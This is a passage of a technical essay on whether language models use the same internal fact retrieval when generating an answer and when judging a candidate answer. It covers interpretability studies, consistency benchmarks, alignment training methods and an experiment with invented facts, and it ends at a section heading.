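# Whether language models judge an answer with the same internal retrieval they use to produce it

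## What the question asks and what evidence could answer it

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. People can ask it a factual question in two ways. A *generator prompt* is an open question, such as "What is the capital of Australia?" A *validator prompt* is a question about whether a given *candidate answer* is correct, such as "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" A model can answer "Sydney" to the first and "No" to the second. One explanation is that the model looks up the capital in the same way both times and something goes wrong afterwards. Another is that it uses different internal mechanisms to judge an answer than to produce one.

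The difference matters to anyone who has a model check its own output. If the model judges an answer with the same retrieval that produced it, it will tend to repeat its mistakes. It has some chance of catching them if it judges the answer another way.

### Disagreement is not the same as a difference in accuracy

*Generator-validator inconsistency* means that a model's verdict on an answer disagrees with what it generates. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) set out to measure it. Consistency does not depend on whether the answer or the verdict is correct. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia, and then whether its answer is right. "Sydney" followed by "No" is inconsistent, although the verdict is correct. "Canberra" followed by "No" is also inconsistent, and the verdict is wrong. "Sydney" followed by "Yes" is consistent,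 although both the answer and the verdict are wrong.

The *generation-verification gap* compares each kind of reply with the truth. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, score generation as the average probability that the model gives the correct answer. Their score for verification is

U = (1 − α) · P("Yes" to a correct candidate) + α · P("No" to a wrong candidate),

where α is the share of wrong candidates. A model that answers "Yes" to everything earns 1 − α without knowing anything, so they subtract what the more common verdict would earn by itself. The wrong candidates also need some care: a model can reject "Banana" as the capital of France much more easily than "London".

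Suppose a model names 80 of 100 capitals correctly and then judges its own 100 answers. It rejects all 20 wrong ones, but also 20 of the right ones. Its answers and its judgments are both 80% accurate, so there is no gap between the two accuracies, even though the model rejected 40 of its own answers. When a model judges its own answers, there cannot be a gap without any rejections, because a model that endorses all its answers judges exactly as accurately as it generates.

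Neither number is enough to identify the mechanism. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 55% and "Sydney" 45%, and the software that samples the output could pick "Sydney". If the model then retrieved Canberra in the same way when asked whether Sydney was correct, it would answer "No". The two answers would disagree because of the random sampling, even though the model used the same retrieval for both. Conversely, a model could use unrelated mechanisms to produce and judge the name of a famous capital, and its answers would still be consistent if both mechanisms got it right.

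### The parts of the network

The models in question are transformers. They work on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words ("Wash" can open "Washington"), and represent each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's early model GPT-2. Each layer adds two contributions to the vector at each position:

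state after the layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output.

This running sum is the *residual stream*. The attention part has several *attention heads*, which each copy information from some positions to others. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward part) works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the *readout* converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

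Attention lets a token draw only on the tokens before it, so the word order of a validator prompt affects what the network can represent at each word. The state at "Sydney" can reflect the mismatch with Australia in "The capital of Australia is Sydney. True or false?" but not in "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", where "Australia" comes later. Experiments with different wordings may therefore find different things at the same word.

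### The early account of factual recall

The standard account of how a model completes a factual sentence dates from 2022 and 2023. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the internal states that lead a GPT-2 model from "The Space Needle is in downtown" to "Seattle". They ran each prompt three ways. In the clean run, they recorded every internal state. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", which usually stops the model from giving the right answer. In the restored run, they kept the noise but put back the clean state at one position and layer, then measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

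Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers store facts and recall them while the network processes the end of the subject's name. They then changed the weights of one such MLP so that the model gave a different answer they chose, and took this success as support for their conclusion.

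Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced where the information goes from there in GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each. They stopped the final position from attending to chosen earlier words over a window of layers, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. For a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", blocking the words of the relation lowered the probability most in earlier layers, by 35 to 45%, while blocking the subject lowered it most in later layers, by up to 60%.

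From this and further tests, Geva and colleagues inferred a three-step sequence. First, the early MLPs *enrich* the subject by adding many things the model associates with it to the state of its last token. Close to half of the 50 words ranked highest in this state were terms from Wikipedia passages about the subject, and switching off the early MLPs cut that share by about 88%. Then information about the relation reaches the final position. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers *extract* the attribute needed to complete the prompt. They saw such an extraction in 68% of the GPT-2 prompts. Just before extraction, the right attribute ranked only about 1,000th among the words in the subject's state, so the heads select the attribute rather than merely pass along a finished answer.

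In the running example, the fact is stored in the weights that add information about cities, animals and currency to the representation of "Australia". Retrieval is this enrichment plus the extraction of "Canberra", and readout turns the result into a token.

Later work has kept this outline but revised most of its details. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that recall in the open model Pythia-2.8b is a sum of several weak contributions. Some heads respond only to the subject and boost its attributes regardless of the question, so "basketball" gets a boost even when the prompt is about Michael Jordan's country. Other heads respond only to the relation and boost many answers of the right type, such as various cities when the prompt is about a capital. The correct answer wins because both kinds of head boost it.

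*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that two heads in a small GPT-2 carry the country's name to the final position, so at least part of the lookup happens there. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) reports that when a question also specifies a year, there are two parallel routes, one through the subject's state and one straight to the final position, and that most questions use both.

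Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed the importance of MLPs in GPT and LLaMA models, but found that the earliest attention layers contributed more in models built on Alibaba's Qwen.

The idea that each fact has a single place in the model has held up worst. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for the smallest set of layers that the subject's state must pass through before the model can give the right answer. The sets averaged about six layers in one model and eight in the other (counting the input embedding as one), often with gaps between them. For over 80% of facts, they also found a different, deeper set that was sufficient. They leave open whether the models ever use these alternative sets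 without intervention.

All these experiments used open prompts, and mostly only ones that the model completed correctly. They show fairly well how a model arrives at a correct answer such as "Canberra", but not how it arrives at a wrong answer such as "Sydney" or a judgment such as "No".

### What changes when the prompt contains a candidate

A candidate answer in the input can cue retrieval. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) started a model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on multi-token answers, while a random first token lowered accuracy. The cue also gives away part of the answer, as Sok and colleagues acknowledge, so a correction does not by itself prove that the model had stored the fact. Still, a validator prompt contains the entire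 candidate and may trigger a retrieval that the open question did not. Psychologists make a similar distinction in people between recall and recognition.

The candidate answer can also compete with the stored fact. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) shows that when a prompt to Pythia-6.9b contains a false statement, some attention heads at the final position favour the stored attribute and others favour the one in the prompt. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) applies the same kind of test to capitals, checking whether each head promotes the memorised city or the one in the text. Including "Sydney" in a validator prompt may therefore strengthen the model's internal support for Sydney just because the word is there.

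The validator also has fewer outputs to choose from. The generator has to pick the right first token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands and then finish the word, whereas the validator only has to answer "Yes" or "No", and random guessing would be right half the time. Some generator errors could therefore arise at readout, after the model has already retrieved the fact. A correct "No" to Sydney is also weak evidence that the model retrieved Canberra, because it could have rejected Sydney for another reason.

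### Three hypotheses about the verdict

Under *retrieve-and-compare*, the validator prompt makes the network retrieve "Canberra" internally, as the generator prompt does, and a later step compares it with "Sydney". Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show that a transformer can learn to do this. Their toy network has a single layer. They trained it on sequences of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, in which the attributes were either both correct or both random, so that checking the first pair helps to predict the last item. In their analysis of what the network learns, any position that can attend to both the first subject and its attribute receives the sum

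β₁ · [correct attribute of the subject] − β₂ · [attribute given] + α₂ · [subject to which the given attribute belongs] − α₁ · [subject given],

where each bracket stands for a vector and the coefficients are positive. Give it Australia and Canberra, and the terms cancel in pairs, completely if the coefficients are equal. Give it Australia and Paris, and nothing cancels: Canberra minus Paris remains, and France minus Australia. The squared length of the sum is larger for the false pair by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂. A normalisation step, which rescales vectors to a standard length, turns that difference into one that a simple linear classifier can pick up.

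This demonstrates what is possible. In the toy world, every attribute belongs to exactly one subject, and "true" means whatever is stated most often about that subject in the training data. The toy results cannot show whether large models do the same with capitals, which remains an open question.

In the *association check*, the network answers "Yes" when its stored knowledge strongly links the question with the candidate, without retrieving the answer itself. The recall experiments found components that such a check could use. The enriched state at "Australia" holds many attributes before extraction selects one, and the subject heads described by Chughtai and colleagues release some of them regardless of the question. An association check should be prone to accept Sydney, which is closely associated with Australia, and much less prone to accept Vienna. But retrieve-and-compare can produce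 the same pattern of errors if the retrieval itself wavers between Canberra and Sydney, so counting errors cannot distinguish the two mechanisms.

In a *surface check*, the model judges an answer from features of the text, without using the stored fact. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case in arithmetic, where small models judge a worked sum with attention heads that detect matching numbers. For capitals, the feature might be that the candidate is a city, or that the sentence sounds familiar. Such a check can reject "Banana", but it would distinguish Canberra from Sydney only if some feature of the wording happened to correlate with the correct answer.

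The hypotheses can all be partly right about the same model. Contributions to the residual stream add up, so a verdict may depend partly on a comparison and partly on plausibility.

The phrase "the same retrieval" covers three separate questions, and these accounts also differ on them. Producing and judging an answer share storage if both prompts depend on the same weights for the fact, retrieval if the same steps bring the fact to where it can affect the output, and readout if the same late components turn the result into tokens. Retrieve-and-compare implies shared retrieval, and normally shared storage too. An association check can use the same storage as generation without retrieving the answer. A surface check shares neither storage nor retrieval with generation. Readout must differ at some point because "Canberra" and "No" are different words, though components that prepare a short reply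 to a question may well serve both tasks.

### Four methods and their weak points

*Activation patching* copies an internal state from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes. The restored run of Meng and colleagues is an early example, and many later studies replace the noise with a second sensible prompt. To test for shared retrieval, researchers can insert the state that carries "Paris" in "What is the capital of France?" into a run on a validator prompt about Australia. The main weakness is that the insertion can put the network into a condition it never reaches by itself. Results also depend on the exact intervention. When Choe and colleagues restored early attention outputs in Qwen models, the right answer recovered strongly, which suggested that those outputs play a large role. Corrupting the outputs instead had little effect, but setting them to zero again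 suggested a large role.

*Ablation* means disabling chosen components, for example by setting their output to zero, and measuring what the model can no longer do. Removing enough of any network harms it, so an ablation needs a control in which an equally large set of components, chosen at random or for another purpose, is removed. A lack of damage is also hard to interpret, because other components sometimes compensate for the missing ones, which is called self-repair.

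*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) used ablation to test whether models use the same stored facts for different question formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. For each fact and format, the researchers searched for a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons whose removal would reduce accuracy only on that fact in that format. In one model, for facts about official languages, removal cut accuracy on the target by 29 to 89% and on everything else by at most 8%. The paper concludes that models store facts separately for each task.

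That claim is stronger than the experiment supports. The search penalised any component whose removal hurt another format, so it would tend to miss the parts that formats share. It does show that each format depends on some parts of its own. Those parts include attention heads, which could be involved in retrieval as easily as in storage. True-or-false verdicts were the hardest to isolate. On a scale where 0 means a clean separation, they scored 0.25, compared with an average of 0.11 for formats that require an answer.

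A *circuit* is a small set of components and connections that accounts causally for a behaviour. Patching every connection one by one takes too long in a large model, so Bertolazzi and colleagues estimate each connection's effect from its gradient, keep those with the largest effects, and check *faithfulness*, which is how much of the full model's behaviour the circuit reproduces. Two circuits can then be compared by their overlap, but the result depends heavily on how overlap is measured. In one model, their circuits for two kinds of arithmetic error had 53 and 245 connections, with 49 in common. Dividing the shared connections by the size of the smaller circuit, as they do, gives an overlap of 0.92, while dividing by the total number of distinct connections in the two circuits gives about 0.2. Even a large overlap does not prove that one behaviour depends on the other, because any two questions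 share work such as reading the prompt and formatting a reply, and the same connection can carry different content at different times. A better test is to disable the shared part and see whether both behaviours fail.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal states, such as whether the statement in the prompt is true. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Ravfogel and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model's output sometimes disagrees with the truth signal inside it. According to the same literature, that signal may also partly reflect peculiarities of the dataset. Given enough examples, a probe that looks for "Canberra" can learn by itself to match internal states about Australia with that label, so it has to be tested on countries that were absent from its training.

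### What each hypothesis predicts

The table takes the validator prompt "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" as its example.

| | Retrieve-and-compare | Association check | Surface check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Inserting an extracted "Paris" makes the model accept Paris and reject Canberra | Changing the enriched state of "Australia" alters the verdict; inserting an extracted answer does little | Only states that carry the relevant features of the text alter the verdict |
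| Ablation | Removing the heads that extract answers for generator prompts also harms verdicts, more than an equal-sized control does | Removing those heads harms generation only; removing the enrichment harms both | Removing the stored fact harms generation and leaves verdicts as they were |
| Probing | "Canberra" is readable where the verdict forms, although the candidate is Sydney | The strength of the link to Sydney is readable there; "Canberra" need not be | Plausibility or a match in the text is readable there; "Canberra" need not be |
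| Order across layers | The answer appears first, the verdict afterwards | The verdict can form once the subject is enriched, before any extraction | The verdict can form before the network has retrieved the fact |

Some of these tests are more informative than others. In the probing row, where the probe finds Canberra matters as much as whether it finds it. The enriched state at "Australia" should contain Canberra among its many attributes under every hypothesis except perhaps the last, so finding it there doesn't settle which hypothesis is right. If the verdict forms before the answer appears, that is strong evidence against retrieve-and-compare, provided the experimenter hasn't missed an earlier copy of the answer elsewhere. The reverse order is compatible with all three hypotheses, because the network may retrieve Canberra without using it to reach the verdict.

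Patching in a different answer comes closest to a direct test, because it changes what the network has retrieved without changing the prompt's text. If the verdict changes to match the inserted answer, the network is making some kind of comparison. If it doesn't, the result is ambiguous, because the network might have retrieved Canberra again from another set of layers, through the spare routes that Hochman and colleagues found. A convincing negative result would require blocking those routes too.

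## Benchmarks that ask a model to judge its own answers

In 2023, ChatGPT could answer "15" when asked for 7 + 8 and then reply "False" to the claim that 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava et al., 2023) opens with this example and presents the first systematic benchmark of this generator-validator inconsistency.

The obvious score is the share of its own answers that a model calls correct. But a model that says "Yes" to everything would score 100%. Li and colleagues repair this in two ways, depending on the task. In some tasks, the generator prompt asks at random for a correct answer (r = 1) or a deliberately wrong one (r = −1). If v is 1 when the verdict is "True" and −1 when it is "False", then

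c = 1 if v = r, and 0 otherwise,

and consistency is the average of c. A model that always says "True" now gets about 50%. In the other tasks, the validator prompt offers two options, A and B, in random order, and r records which letter belongs to the answer the model put forward as the right one.

The table gives the percentage of consistent pairs for two OpenAI models and the open model Alpaca-30B.

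| Task | What the model generates | What it then judges | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A right and a wrong answer to a sum | Whether an answer is correct | 67.7 | 75.6 | 53.9 |
| Plan arithmetic | An equation with one number changed to reach (or miss) a new total | Whether the equation holds | 66.0 | 62.0 | 50.2 |
| Harmful questions | A harmless or a harmful reply | Whether the reply is harmful | – | – | 51.6 |
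| Prompt prioritisation | A text that fits a given persona, despite a conflicting task | Which of two personas wrote it | 79.6 | 52.0 | 49.0 |
| Question answering | A right and a misleading answer to a trivia question | Which of the two is right | 89.6 | 95.3 | 79.9 |
| Style transfer | A rewrite in a given style | Whether the original or the rewrite has more of it | 92.6 | 94.3 | 74.6 |

The averages were 79.1% for GPT-3.5, 75.8% for GPT-4 and 59.9% for Alpaca-30B. The OpenAI models have no score for harmful questions because they gave the same stock reply every time. These results are all for models from 2023.

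The trivia questions are the most similar to asking for a capital, and GPT-4 was very consistent on them. But to be consistent, the model only had to prefer its own answer to a decoy it had also written. Either retrieve-and-compare or an association check would produce that preference. A surface check could too, if models tend to write decoys that are recognizable from their surface features.

Newer models are still inconsistent when they judge their own answers. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on concepts such as Bayes' rule. The models generated examples or properties of a concept and then judged them. Average agreement ranged from 0.60 to 0.91 depending on the test, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, calculated as (observed − chance) / (1 − chance). These scores are not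 comparable with the 2023 percentages, because the tests concern general concepts and use a different scale.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Li and colleagues also tried to remove the inconsistency. They had Alpaca-30B generate and judge answers, threw away the pairs in which the answer and verdict disagreed, and trained the model further on the rest to raise the probability of both the answer and the verdict. This required no information about which answers were true. They then repeated the process with the improved model.

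Average consistency rose from 65.1% to 85.9% after one round of training and 94.1% after three. The starting figure is higher than in the table mainly because the model could reason step by step on the two arithmetic tasks. Training on all the pairs, including the inconsistent ones, left consistency at 63.4%. Training on one set of trivia questions also raised consistency on a different set, from 71.4% for the original model to 86.1%.

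On trivia questions, consistency rose from 79.9% to 96.4%, but generator accuracy rose only from 66.3% to 67.5%, and validator accuracy from 65.4% to 69.6%. The model still got about a third of the questions wrong but disagreed with itself on fewer than 4%, so it must have endorsed most of its wrong answers. In plan arithmetic, consistency rose from 82.4% after the first round to 97.0% after the third, while generator accuracy fell from 63.1% to 47.5%. Consistency can therefore increase without closing the accuracy gap that Davidson and colleagues measure.

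Mancoridis and Hitzig found a related pattern in medicine. Models that were more consistent with themselves repeated more mistakes from a set confirmed by physicians, even after allowing for their scores on medical exam questions. Within a single model, however, consistency on a particular concept did not predict mistakes on that concept. The pattern is a correlation across a handful of models, so it can't show that consistency causes mistakes.

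Researchers are still interested in this kind of training. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should optimise models for self-consistency much more broadly.

### A cutoff can create disagreement

Suppose a model uses the same evidence to name the capital of Australia and to judge whether a given city is the capital. The evidence gives Sydney a probability of 0.40, Canberra 0.35 and Melbourne 0.25. The model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital, because Sydney is the most probable candidate. But if it says "Yes" only when a probability is above 0.5, it says "No" when asked whether Sydney is the capital.

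It would also reject Canberra and Melbourne. This model will reject any answer it gives, even though there is only one retrieval and no random sampling.

Whether the model counts as consistent can depend on the test's format. In a true-or-false test, its verdict on Sydney counts as inconsistent. If the validator prompt asks it to choose between Sydney and Melbourne, it picks Sydney and counts as consistent. The two tasks with the highest scores in the 2023 benchmark both used this A/B format, which may partly explain their scores. The format can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 scored only 52.0% on prompt prioritisation, which also used it.

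### Comparing scores instead of verdicts

Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, avoid the cutoff by comparing probabilities over a whole set of candidates, including ones the model would be unlikely to generate. Each pair of a question and a candidate gets two scores:

validator score = log [P("Yes") / P("No")]

generator score = log [P(candidate) / (1 − P(candidate))]

The candidate's probability is calculated from its first token only. Consistency is the Pearson correlation between the two scores, multiplied by 100, so 100 means the points lie exactly on a rising line. The three Australian cities would get generator scores of −0.41, −0.62 and −1.10, and each city's validator score would equal its generator score. The correlation would therefore be perfect, although the model rejects every city.

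Real models' judgments can disagree with the answers they produce. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, gave "fruit" as the most likely next word after "Olives are a kind of" but answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. It accepted that a poodle is a mammal but gave "mammal" a fairly low probability after "A poodle is a kind of".

On questions about categories like these, the correlation was 76.4. Much of that came from both scores being higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The correlation was 54.8 among right answers alone, and 19.4 for trivia questions, where the dataset contained only right answers.

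To raise the correlation, Rodriguez and colleagues train the validator to rank candidates in the same order as the generator. They take two question-candidate pairs and call the one with the higher generator probability w and the other l. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

L = −log σ(β · [log P("Yes" | w) − log P("Yes" | l)]),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly differences count. The loss is small when the validator is more willing to say "Yes" to w than to l.

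This raised the correlation by an average of 31.8 points across three small models and four tasks. For Gemma-2-2B, the correlation rose from 76.4 to 94.2 on categories and from 19.4 to 56.8 on trivia. Training the generator to follow the validator worked less well.

On trivia, Gemma became more consistent but much worse at answering the questions. A measure of how near the top the generator ranks the right answer (100 if it always comes first) fell from 52.8 to 9.6, and the share of right answers that the validator accepted fell from 63.7% to 39.8%. The two Llama models lost little generator accuracy on the same task.

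### Questions with many right answers

Comparing scores causes a new problem when a question has several right answers, because the same beliefs can produce very different scores. Suppose someone asks a model to name one of the 20 standard amino acids, and the model is 99% sure of each of the 20. It can name only one at a time, so if it is equally likely to name any of them, each gets a generation probability of about 5%. Asked whether leucine is an amino acid, the same model answers "Yes" with 99% probability.

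This model would pass as consistent on a test that only checks its verdict on the answer it generated. A correlation across questions can also mislead. The generator gives Sydney 40% and leucine 5%, while the validator gives Sydney 40% and leucine 99%, so they rank the two answers in opposite orders. RankAlign draws its pairs from different questions, so it could train the validator to be more confident about Sydney than about leucine. The same problem may partly explain the poodle example, since the generator has to split its probability between "mammal" and "dog".

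Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, set out what the two scores should look like in a consistent model. They also deal with word frequency, because "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can both be right, but people write the first far more often.

Their consistent agent is uncertain about which answers belong on the complete list of right answers. It assigns a probability to every possible list. As a validator, it gives an answer y the total probability of all the lists that contain y. As a generator, it draws a list according to those probabilities and picks an answer from it, never one that is missing from the list. This gives

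P_G(y) = P_V(y) · s(y),

where P_V is the validator's probability, P_G is the generator's, and s(y) is the average chance of picking y when it is on the list. With capitals, each list contains one city, so s is 1 and both probabilities for Sydney are 0.40. With amino acids, s is 0.05, and leucine gets 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495. Both models are fully consistent by this definition.

To compare the scores of a real model, s has to go. The trick is to ask the model for a wrong answer as well. A consistent agent then gives y with probability

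P_W(y) = (1 − P_V(y)) · s′(y),

where s′(y) is the average chance of picking y when it is not on the list of right answers. Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives

P_V / (1 − P_V) = (P_G / P_W) · (s′ / s).

If a common word is as popular among wrong answers as among right ones, s′ / s is 1 and drops out. For leucine, P_W would be 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. The ratio is then 0.0495 / 0.0005 = 99, which matches the validator's odds of 0.99 / 0.01. For an amino acid that the model mentions a tenth as often, both probabilities are a tenth as large, so the ratio is still 99.

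Nobody can measure s′ / s directly in a language model, so Rodriguez and colleagues assume it is close to 1. For a correlation among the candidate answers to one question, it would be enough for the ratio to be the same for all of them. Language models may also be bad at giving wrong answers on request. As an alternative, the researchers divide P_G by the probability of the answer text with no question before it.

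Without any training, these corrections raised the correlation for Gemma-2-9B on category questions from 31.5 to 48.0 and 50.0, so some of the apparent inconsistency came from how common the words are. The corrections are less reliable elsewhere. On programming problems with Gemma-4-31B, asking for wrong answers raised the correlation from 34.1 to 38.5, but dividing by the probability of the text alone lowered it to 22.4.

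Rodriguez and colleagues then trained models with the corrected scores, this time teaching the generator to follow the validator, which was more accurate on these tasks. They compared only candidates for the same question and included some examples with known answers. On the programming problems, the correlation reached 76.3, against 49.0 for the best earlier method. On category questions, the new method did about as well as RankAlign (73.8 and 75.2 for Gemma-2-9B). The tests used fixed sets of candidates, so they don't show whether the model would give better answers on its own.

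### A bias towards "yes" or "no"

A model may also favour one of the two words regardless of the question. In the scores above, this would add a constant to the evidence in the validator's output. Suppose the evidence gives Canberra a probability of 0.70, a score of 0.85. A constant of −1 lowers the score to −0.15, so the model says "No" with a probability of 54% because of an error at readout, even though retrieval worked.

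Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, looked for such a bias in 29 models. Their questions concern words such as "probably" and "might": if someone is probably coming to the party, is it true that they might come? They balanced the questions so that "Yes" and "No" were each right in comparable cases, and calculated

bias = accuracy when "Yes" is right − accuracy when "No" is right.

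Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, was right 94% of the time when the correct answer was "Yes" and 10% when it was "No". A small Gemma 4 model leaned strongly towards "No". Claude Opus 4.7 also leaned towards "No" (57% right on "Yes" and 82% on "No"), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned slightly towards "Yes" (74% and 64%). Only nine of the models did better than chance on both answers. These questions test logic, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the numbers do not apply to factual questions.

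The wording of a question can also change the verdict. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models to judge legal texts, first by choosing between two options, such as "Valid" and "Void", and then by answering an equivalent yes/no question, such as "Is this clause valid?" With the yes/no wording, answers on the "no" side rose by 31 to 203% in English but showed no clear pattern in German and Polish.

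Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" regardless of its meaning, because they also often said "no" when he asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", where "no" means that the clause is valid. But a model that stuck to its original choices would have said "no" to that question as often as it had chosen the first option. GPT-4o would then have said "no" 2,129 times, but it did so only 1,476 times. The other four models fell even further short. A better description is that the yes/no questions made all five models more inclined to reject the claim, whether that meant saying "no" or "yes". Alternatively, the original question may have biased the models towards the option that came first.

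A preference for the word "no" would arise at readout, but a tendency to reject claims could arise earlier in the network.

The 2026 alignment study contains a stronger hint of a problem at readout. For programming problems, the untrained Gemma-4-31B validator scored a correct program above an incorrect one about 91% of the time, but only 71% of its yes/no verdicts were right. The scores ranked programs quite well, so the cutoff between yes and no seems to have been in the wrong place. Training raised the share of correct verdicts to 88% but improved the ranking by only about three points. In the instruction-following task, the validator was prompted to answer "NO" when uncertain, which calls for a strict cutoff like the one in the Sydney example.

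### What the answers reveal about retrieval

The scores or verdicts can disagree while retrieval stays the same, because of a cutoff, a choice among many right answers or a bias towards one word. GPT-4's inconsistency rate of 24% therefore doesn't mean that it retrieved a quarter of the answers differently when judging them.

If a question has one right answer, neither a cutoff nor a constant bias changes the order of the candidates. So neither can explain why a model generates "Sydney" as its most probable answer for Australia's capital but prefers "Canberra" when asked to choose between the two. The model may have retrieved the fact differently, or it may have used the same retrieval and got a different result because the word "Canberra" in the prompt cued the stored fact. An A/B test can find such reversals, but the answers alone don't show which explanation is right.

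Agreement after training doesn't establish whether the generator and validator share retrieval either. Li and colleagues and both alignment studies train on outputs, and several internal changes can produce the same outputs. The validator might start to use the generator's retrieval, the two might keep separate retrieval and learn to give matching results, or the readout might change while retrieval stays the same. Gemma's trivia answers collapsed under RankAlign, which shows that the scores can come to agree without the model retrieving the right answer more often.

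The gains on new questions suggest that the models did more than memorise matching replies. Training Gemma-2-2B on categories with RankAlign raised its correlation on trivia by 19.7 points. But training it to predict the last word of a passage lowered the trivia correlation by 21.4 points, so the learned change does not always carry over. Where it does, the model could have learned a new way of retrieving facts or a new way of turning scores into "Yes" and "No". The 2025 RankAlign paper leaves the origin of the inconsistency to future work on internal mechanisms.

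## Invented facts followed through training

Canberra appears so often in a language model's training data that testing the model afterwards can't show whether it first learned to name Australia's capital or to recognise it. Davidson and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching models facts about things that don't exist. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 25 facts in each of six categories, including medicine, religion and politics, and ten paraphrases of each fact. One of the 150 facts is that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease.

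They trained eight open models on the resulting 1,500 sentences. The models were a smaller and a larger version each of Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Phi-4, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The sentences only state the facts. The training included no questions about Hoibalbali, verdicts or sample replies, so it gave the models no more practice with one kind of prompt than with the other.

After each pass through the sentences, the researchers asked for the cure for the disease (the generator prompt) and then whether Hoibalbali was the correct answer to that question (the validator prompt). They asked the validator question once with "correct" and once with "incorrect", so that a model could not score well by always writing "True". As a control, they asked whether Hoibalbali cures malaria. Accuracy on the control questions stayed close to its starting level, so the models did not start to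 label Hoibalbali a cure for everything.

These controls are easy, though. A right pair has two invented names, while a wrong pair has one invented and one real, so a model could tell them apart by accepting any pair in which both names seem to come from the new material. Davidson and colleagues reasonably chose real diseases because it is unclear whether an imaginary drug cures a second imaginary disease. But swapping the cures of two invented diseases would have better tested whether the models had learned which cure belongs to which disease.

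The validator prompt also told the models to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. A model could have named the cure in its written reasoning and then compared it with the candidate, and the accuracy scores would not show this. Grading is less of a concern, because a program searched the replies for the invented names, and regrading with another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gave similar results.

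### How large a gap guessing can produce

The generation score of Davidson and colleagues, U_G, is the average probability of the correct answer. When right and wrong candidates are equally common, their verification score simplifies to

U_V = ½ · (share of right candidates accepted) + ½ · (share of wrong candidates rejected).

Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 open questions correctly, accepts 80 of 100 correct candidate answers and rejects 60 of 100 wrong ones. Then U_G is 0.30 and U_V is 0.70, so the raw gap is 0.40.

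Most of that gap could come from guessing, which almost never produces "Hoibalbali" but gets half the verdicts right. Imagine a model that retrieves 30 of the 100 facts, whichever way it is asked, and guesses the rest. It would score 0.30 on open questions and 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65 on verdicts. In general, such a model has

U_V = (1 + U_G) / 2,

even if its guesses lean towards "Yes" or "No", because a lean gains on one kind of candidate what it loses on the other. Only the remaining 0.05 in the example suggests that the validator has access to anything the generator lacks. Subtracting the 0.50 that a constant verdict would earn, as Davidson and colleagues do in their definition of the gap, removes the effect of guessing but leaves a score that can't go above 0.50, while U_G can reach 1.

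### Models learn to judge a fact before they can state it

During training, the models began to accept Hoibalbali as the cure before they could name it themselves. The same order appeared in nearly every category and model. Guessing can't explain this, because acceptance of the right answers rose from its starting level while the controls did not change. With enough further training, the open answers caught up with acceptance.

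To see how the models forget, Davidson and colleagues continued training them on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. As the models assigned less probability to the original sentences, they also became less able to produce the invented answers. Their ability to verify answers held up better, and after open-answer performance had collapsed, it levelled off at a point that still reflected some knowledge of the facts.

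In both phases, the model accepts Hoibalbali for a time without producing it. This counts against the simplest form of retrieve-and-compare, in which the validator retrieves whatever the generator would have said. If the generator would have named another drug, the validator should reject Hoibalbali. But the hypothesis can easily explain the result if the name in the prompt cues a retrieval that the open question does not.

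### After an update, the old answer still passes

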